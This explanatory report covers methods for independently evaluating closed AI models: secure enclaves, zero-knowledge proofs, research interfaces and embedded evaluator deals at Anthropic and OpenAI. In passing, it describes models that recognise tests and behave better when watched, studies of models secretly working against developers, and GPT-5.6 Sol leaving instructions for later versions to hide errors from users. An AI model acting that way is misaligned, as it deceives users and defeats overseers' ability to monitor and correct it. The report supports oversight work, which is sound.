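Researchers can develop methods on open models before they get access to a closed one. Che and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities came from an open Meta model, and Goyal and colleagues also trained their lie detectors on open models. A reviewer with only three weeks of access to a closed model can save time by testing their tools on an open one first.

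Results about a particular model transfer less well. Even between open models, the accuracy of Goyal and colleagues' text-only detectors varied widely. A closed model may differ more, since it has its own training data and is usually more capable. Some faults may appear only in the most capable models, such as recognising a test without writing that they have. Researchers also cannot learn from open weights about the filters, monitoring and staff access around a closed model at its developer.

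Studying an open model is more informative about a closed one when the same company made both. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and that gpt-oss has a similar personality to the models in its products. A fault in gpt-oss is therefore a reason to look for the same fault in OpenAI's closed models, but only someone with access to those models can check.

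## Can outsiders test a model they are unable to copy?

Commercial chatbots already let people use a model they can't copy. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the user receives only an answer. Several techniques build on this arrangement. Some let a reviewer do more than a customer can, and others give the reviewer, the developer, or both better reason to trust the result.

### Structured access

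*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the basic arrangement. It points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let someone use the tool without giving them the file.

Letting outsiders test a model without being able to copy it takes two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own version of it.

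Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model does not work as a substitute. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not use the model or found replacement code online and could use it fully. A government can reveal how many warheads it has without revealing where they are, but someone who receives a technology usually knows either too little to use it or enough to use it for any purpose.

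An early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach through a web page or an API. OpenAI's motives were partly commercial, and structured access lets the developer decide who sees what. Shevlane says a developer could hand those decisions to another organisation, or a government could regulate them, but structured access does not itself require either.

### Research interfaces

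A research interface would return text, as a customer's interface does, but would also run chosen white-box operations and return the results. Charnock and colleagues recommend this approach, citing a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager.

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model can detect when it is being tested. The reviewer sends 2,000 prompts and asks for the activations at one layer. The developer's machines run the model, record the activations and send them back, and the reviewer uses them to train a detector. The reviewer might also send data for the developer's machines to fine-tune a copy of the model, which the reviewer would then query without receiving the copy itself.

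The list of permitted operations limits what a reviewer can discover. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a single layer gave most of the benefit for detecting lies, so a short list may be enough when the reviewer knows what to look for. But finding an unexpected fault may require an operation that nobody thought to include. The returned values also reveal information about the model, and activations or gradients in bulk would reveal more than the output probabilities that Carlini and colleagues used.

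However good the interface is, the reviewer has to take the developer's word that the model answering the requests is the one customers will get. The developer also sees every request, so it learns the test questions and may train a later model on them, perhaps by accident. Xu and colleagues, cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

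### The five parts of structured transparency

Hiding the questions from the developer and the weights from the reviewer is a case of a more general problem. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) say a system has structured transparency if it enforces rules fixed in advance about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it reveals whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about the contents.

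They divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with a letter. The last column applies the parts to a model evaluation.

| Part | What it means | In a letter | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving private details out of the letter | The score does not reveal the weights or the questions |
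| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | The signature | The evaluator can check that the developer supplied the model it named |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how someone processed the inputs | The wax seal | Both sides can check that the agreed test produced the score |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can be sure that the agreed rules will hold | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the test or redirect the results alone |

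It is hard to verify a claim while keeping the information behind it private. People who prove their age at a bar with a driving licence also reveal their name and address. If they cut out the date of birth and showed only that, no doorman would accept it. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to verify a model's score would normally ask to see the model.

A trusted third party could inspect everything on behalf of both sides, but someone would then have to oversee the third party. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), one attraction of privacy-enhancing technologies for AI governance is that a small organisation can use them to audit information it has no permission to see.

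Cryptographers have several ways to compute on hidden information. Homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted data but needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation divides the work between the parties, which takes less computation but requires them to exchange far more messages. Recent tests on language models have mostly used secure enclaves instead. These run much closer to normal speed, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip.

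### One evaluation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The users also need to know what program the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software is altered even slightly. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed list is called an attestation. A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, but if the source code is public, outsiders can rebuild the program and check whether the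 hashes match.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions about chemical weapons and a developer has an unreleased model. Under the method that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, the evaluation would go like this:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side requests an attestation and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. If any differ, it sends nothing.
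3. If necessary, each side supplies a dummy version of its model or questions so that the other can write code that works with it.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the encrypted questions and the scoring code.
5. Each side reads and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them, and shuts down.

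The code review in the fifth step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined that coordinates these steps, lets each side black out passages. A companion tool checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This lets a developer hide how its model multiplies numbers but not an instruction to send itself the questions.

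The weights are safest when only small results can leave the enclave. A percentage with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it fits into two bytes. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each, fills about four gigabytes. Carrying that much data out would take two billion such scores. But a score alone doesn't show the evaluator why the model failed. Full answers would, but they would also be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse them.

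### The pilots: from GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and staff from the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public set of biology data stood in for AISI's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

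The researcher in that pilot could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation. The test also protected no real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the main goal for this reason.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as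 chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues give no scores in their technical report on the pilot, so the report is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. Google calls the model "frontier class", but it was a lightweight model that customers could already use, so Google risked much less than it would with its best unreleased system.

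AVERI's questions also had weaker protection than the term "double-blind" suggests. AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from the cloud provider, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its questions, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

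It is uncertain how well the method works for larger models. The chip in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is a version that runs across many machines. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal information about the model. The new report puts the slowdown at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from a measurement in the pilot.

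Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing speed. They hope a standard process will eventually make an attestation as easy to check as the padlock icon in a web browser.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

An evaluation in an enclave can show that a particular file produced a particular score, but the developer could still sell a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for linking the evaluated model to the one the developer sells.

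An enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which compares the loaded model's fingerprint with the published record and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with signed evidence that it came from the audited model, and a customer who receives a harmful one could show this evidence to a regulator. The check would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

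Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran the model in Amazon's enclaves, on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. To fit the model into the available memory, they compressed each weight to four bits.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
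| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, less compressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At these speeds, the enclave would take about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference came from the slower processor, since the enclave itself only doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a GPU, like the one in Google's pilot, could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

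Compression also affected the result. The model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, while the version on the GPU answered 58.9%, partly because it could handle longer inputs. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. Tests of the compressed model may therefore underestimate the dangerous capabilities of the one people use.

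The audit can be tied to the product only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so each update needs a new audit. The fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the filters or the system prompt, so a developer could weaken those after the audit unless the record included them. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer before the test, but not from the model during it. If the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result, the score will be misleading even though the enclave recorded it correctly.

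Enclaves also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on them, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Users can refuse to trust chips with known weaknesses, but that doesn't protect them from undiscovered ones. An auditor could repeat the evaluation on enclaves from several manufacturers, which makes the score more reliable but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose each of three types has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that all three are broken, leaving no reliable score, is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is broken and leaks the weights or the questions is about 14%.

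Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make cyber tests safer. They suggest that if a model altered the test software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But they describe the chip as computing fingerprints when the software loads, so it would miss a later change unless something triggered a new measurement. The fingerprint check also would not have prevented the incidents in AISI's July 2026 tests, because the models there acted through an internet connection that AISI had given them.

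### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the statement could be that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 83% on a certain set of 1,000 questions.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to one model without revealing that model. It then runs the test and translates the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct. A program then uses the equations to produce a short proof that the developer has weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights, and checking it is usually much faster than rerunning the test.

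The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because a language model performs billions of calculations for each token and the proof has to cover all of them. A 2024 system by South and colleagues produces such proofs for machine learning models, but Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as running the model, the proof for a ten-minute test would take about a week. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably still had to become more efficient before anyone could use them reliably at scale.

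These proofs also hide less than an enclave does, because the developer performs the calculation and so has to see the questions. The evaluator then can't safely reuse those questions on the next model. Proofs are better suited to narrow claims that outsiders need to check without trusting anyone's hardware. For example, a developer might prove to a foreign regulator that its released model is the one that obtained a published score. Proofs might also help with claims about training data, and Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues on this use.

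### Comparing the methods with a supervised room

A developer can do without most of this technology by inviting reviewers to work on its machines in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions: rooms for reading documents, escorts, background checks, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. The table compares the supervised room with the other methods.

| Method | Does it stop copying? | Does it stop misuse of answers? | Does it prove that the tested model is the deployed one? | Does it allow exploratory work? | Does it hide the test from the developer? |
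|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary structured access | Protects the weights, but not against distillation | Partly, through filters and monitoring | No | Yes, but only with prompts | No |
| Research interface | Protects the weights, but results can reveal parts of the model | Partly, through monitoring | No | Yes, within the permitted operations | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the hardware is sound and little data leaves | Only if the evaluator receives scores instead of answers | Yes, if customers also use the model in an enclave | Poorly | Yes |
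| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator receives only a score | Yes, if the developer also proves which model gives each answer | No | No |
| Supervised room | Yes, if reviewers can't export files | Partly, since reviewers can still remember answers | No, though reviewers can inspect records | Yes | No |

The table shows a conflict between keeping the test secret and preventing misuse. Under structured access, a developer can watch for a reviewer who collects answers in bulk or asks for help with an attack. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the Gemini pilot, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. This caused little concern with a lightweight model. If the model were more capable and had its safeguards off, the developer could not notice misuse as it happened, so it would have to vet the evaluator carefully and agree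 beforehand on the number of questions and on who could read the answers.

Reviewers can work much faster in the room because they can follow up a strange result at once, whereas in an enclave both sides would first have to approve any new code. In the 2024 pilot, everything except the transfer and computation took nearly 27 minutes. If each new idea took that long to approve, 40 ideas would take about 18 hours. Approving a broad set of operations in advance would avoid much of the delay, but it would also give a dishonest reviewer more ways to get information out.

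Testing in the room produces little evidence for people who were not there. The public has to trust the reviewers, who have to trust that the developer showed them the right model. The developer can also watch the reviewers work and learn what they look for. And each team needs escorts and supervised machines, so a developer can host only a few teams at a time.

Both sides could instead send their secrets to a neutral organisation. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for this, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. Experts submit original test data, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. This is much simpler than a cryptographic protocol, but both sides have to trust NIST. If a developer submits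 a model's weights, a thief can try to steal them from NIST's computers instead of the developer's. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, so they could need to trust NIST less.

A developer could combine these methods. Reviewers could first spend several weeks in a supervised room or at a research interface, looking for faults nobody expected. They could then write new questions about each fault, keep them secret, and run them in an enclave on the final version of the model and after every update. The developer would know which faults the reviewers had found but not the exact questions, so it would be harder for the developer to train the model to pass the test. For a model too large for one chip, the enclave tests would depend on the multi-machine version that Google and its partners have yet to build.

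## What do reviewers get when they work inside the company?

Reviewers in a supervised room see only what the developer brings them during the visit. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the company, often for weeks or months, with access to its internal material. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators and give them access like an employee's. By late November, the terms of six such arrangements were at least partly public.

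### Why bring the reviewers inside?

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists what embedded evaluators can do that earlier testers could not. They can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Someone who tests a finished model through a login is unlikely to learn any of this.

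Embedding should also improve containment, because less material has to leave the company when reviewers work inside it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the material in private and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

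Having evaluators work inside the company protects well against theft. The weights stay on the company's servers, and an evaluator who uses a company laptop in the company's office does not need a contractor's login that a stranger could use. It protects less well against leaks of training methods, because evaluators will still remember them when they leave. Evaluators will also publish something at the end, and both companies have worried mainly about what they might remember and publish.

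OpenAI tried a small version of this before the pledges. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions. These terms kept the files fairly safe, but readers of the summary couldn't tell how much was missing.

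### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, matched the commitment the same day and used the phrase "employee-like access". Both companies also made promises about publication. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

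The promise about publication matters as much as the one about access. Employees see a great deal but are allowed to publish almost none of it, so evaluators with only the same rights could tell the public almost nothing.

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

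On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcement at length in his newsletter, thezvi, noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The announcement instead cited the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September that calls for independent assessments but does not specify how to conduct them.

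### What the agreements allow

The terms of access differ widely, even among evaluators at the same company. The first table covers what each team examines, and the second covers the conditions of its work. "Alignment" means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a model by rewarding good attempts at tasks.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Material seen | Contact with staff |
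|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Testing and red-teaming models, assessing alignment, testing safeguards | Unclear; both companies plan to invest over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's" promised, with details unsettled | Direct contact promised |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Under way by 15 October; end date unclear | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Unclear |
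| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; start date unclear | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, RL records, flagged behaviour | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; a second study, of monitoring, still under discussion | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
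| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the model's internals | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

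| Arrangement | On-site security and staff approval | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic pays | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms, apparently including Faculty |
| METR at Anthropic | Company equipment and office space for six people | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR controls its conclusions; Anthropic may redact sensitive information |
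| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people work within OpenAI; approval rules unclear | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | "Safety arrangements" agreed but not described | METR takes no money from AI companies | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site devices; OpenAI approves each person | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
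| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings and lessons as the work proceeds |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that OpenAI has already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users.

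Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has usefully agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would often have to take OpenAI's word for why something was withheld. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work is therefore one of the deal's most important terms. Apollo considers that right essential, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If OpenAI withholds the records for one of the four claims, Apollo can tell readers that it could not assess that claim.

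Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than METR had wanted. In October, it proposed assessing alignment by estimating the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Outside experimenters, METR said in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

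OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. Within the one training run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more, but it can't follow a lead into a different run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce first raises disputes with a contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If this fails, it can go to the committee directly.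 The committee will receive the complete report without redactions.

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it may publish results only about models already released. The two sides plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. They have not settled the details.

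Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its specialists study how models work internally, and their findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models. This work may make a model safer, but it isn't designed to show outsiders whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

Faculty's independence is also open to question, because Anthropic pays for its work and has other business with its parent company, Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use its Claude models. In September, Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funds to pay for such work in the long term.

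METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems the closest to the original pledge. The six evaluators can use almost the same tools as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

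A METR report shows how much such redactions can remove. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up AI research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the report in German. Anthropic gave METR access to interviews and to internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

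METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence, METR said, was open to several interpretations. Readers can't check the interpretation METR chose, and METR acknowledges that they must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This is still better than the July pilot at OpenAI, because readers know that evidence was withheld.

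### The argument over publication

On 5 October, weeks after the promise of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take company methods to rivals. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

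Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

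Reuters relied on anonymous sources for what the companies wanted in private, but Anthropic confirmed part of the account. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control", even if it applies only to newcomers and only for a time. Approval also gives a company more power than redaction does, because the company can delay the whole report until the evaluator softens a conclusion, rather than only remove facts from it.

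Redaction is hard to limit, too, because the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new training method made a model more deceptive. Readers need some details of the method to judge the claim, but competitors would like to have those details too. The company may have good grounds for removing them, but it also benefits if the finding looks weaker as a result.

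### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

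Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

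OpenAI gave a different account the next day, in a note printed by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It also said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

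Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal, but it means outsiders cannot check the accusation.

The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators whichever account is true. An employee who hears that a colleague was fired over his dealings with METR, but isn't told what he did wrong, has good reason to say very little to the next evaluator. If the three did break a clear rule, OpenAI could make employees less wary by publishing the rule, with examples of what they may discuss.

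### Do the pilots fall short of the pledge?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has no obvious reason to understate the access OpenAI gave it, so its account is better evidence than complaints from people outside the agreements.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the reviewers' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said conversations with employees matter because they show evaluators their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

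Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. He argued that embedded auditing fails if the company hires the auditors for one specific job. Mowshowitz welcomed the four pilots as a first step but pointed out that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer, because it would look at how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

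OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Nobody has settled such standards, as Anthropic had also said in September, but that doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the pilots. "Employee-like access" can already be judged against what a comparable employee can see. Proposals for minimum conditions also existed. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic had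 also given METR access close to that of its own risk team a month earlier, so a company could offer more without waiting for a standard.

The promise of deeper access is more plausible, though nobody can check it yet. The pilots already go well beyond some earlier work. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 person-days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days. A company that has never hosted evaluators for months at a time may also reasonably want to start with limited projects.

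Transluce's list of requests and refusals should provide some evidence of whether OpenAI's reply was sincere. The reply will look sincere if the assessment in early 2027 covers more models and OpenAI refuses fewer requests. If the later agreements keep the same scopes and lists of approved employees, Korbak's interpretation will look more plausible.

### Which restrictions actually limit diffusion?

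One way to judge a restriction is by what a vetted evaluator could spread if the company lifted it, and who could use that information.

The rule that devices stay on the premises is easy to justify because it protects code, transcripts and model access from theft, and evaluators lose little beyond the convenience of working at home. Screening evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest also makes sense, provided the company gives a reason for each rejection. Otherwise the company could turn away the people most likely to find a fault. An escort can stop an evaluator from copying files, but employees may speak less freely when the escort is listening.

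A ban on working at two companies at once protects against rivals rather than terrorists. It also reduces the already small supply of qualified evaluators. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban could sensibly apply to individual evaluators but not to whole organisations.

Slack is a harder case because an evaluator with full access could read about methods that have no bearing on safety and remember them in a later job. But Slack may also contain a frank warning that never reached a formal report. A company could limit the risk to its trade secrets by supervising searches or opening only the channels of the teams under review, so it doesn't need to exclude evaluators completely.

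The list of approved employees does much less to contain capabilities. Everyone on the evaluation team has already agreed to confidentiality, and OpenAI can remove secrets from the report before publication. Talking to one more engineer adds only the risk of spreading what the evaluator might remember. But the list can greatly weaken scrutiny. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a fault, and evaluators may speak freely to 30. If the company chose those 30 at random, the chance that at least one of them knew about the fault would be about 26%. It would be higher if the company chose people from the relevant team, and zero if it left those 10 people off the list to hide the fault.

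Apollo's rule on publishing what employees say also does little for containment, since OpenAI can already redact confidential details. Requiring an attestation guards against mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering something or repeating a rumour, but it also gives OpenAI control over claims that Apollo can't confirm in any other way. Apollo could instead publish such claims as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's response.

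"Technical infeasibility" is unrelated to diffusion. Some data may be impossible to extract in four months, but infeasibility is a poor excuse for withholding data that a company's own researchers use every day.

Redactions can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading when they remove an answer about making a weapon or a method for defeating a model's safeguards. Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions to METR's report. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which serves its business as well as safety. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

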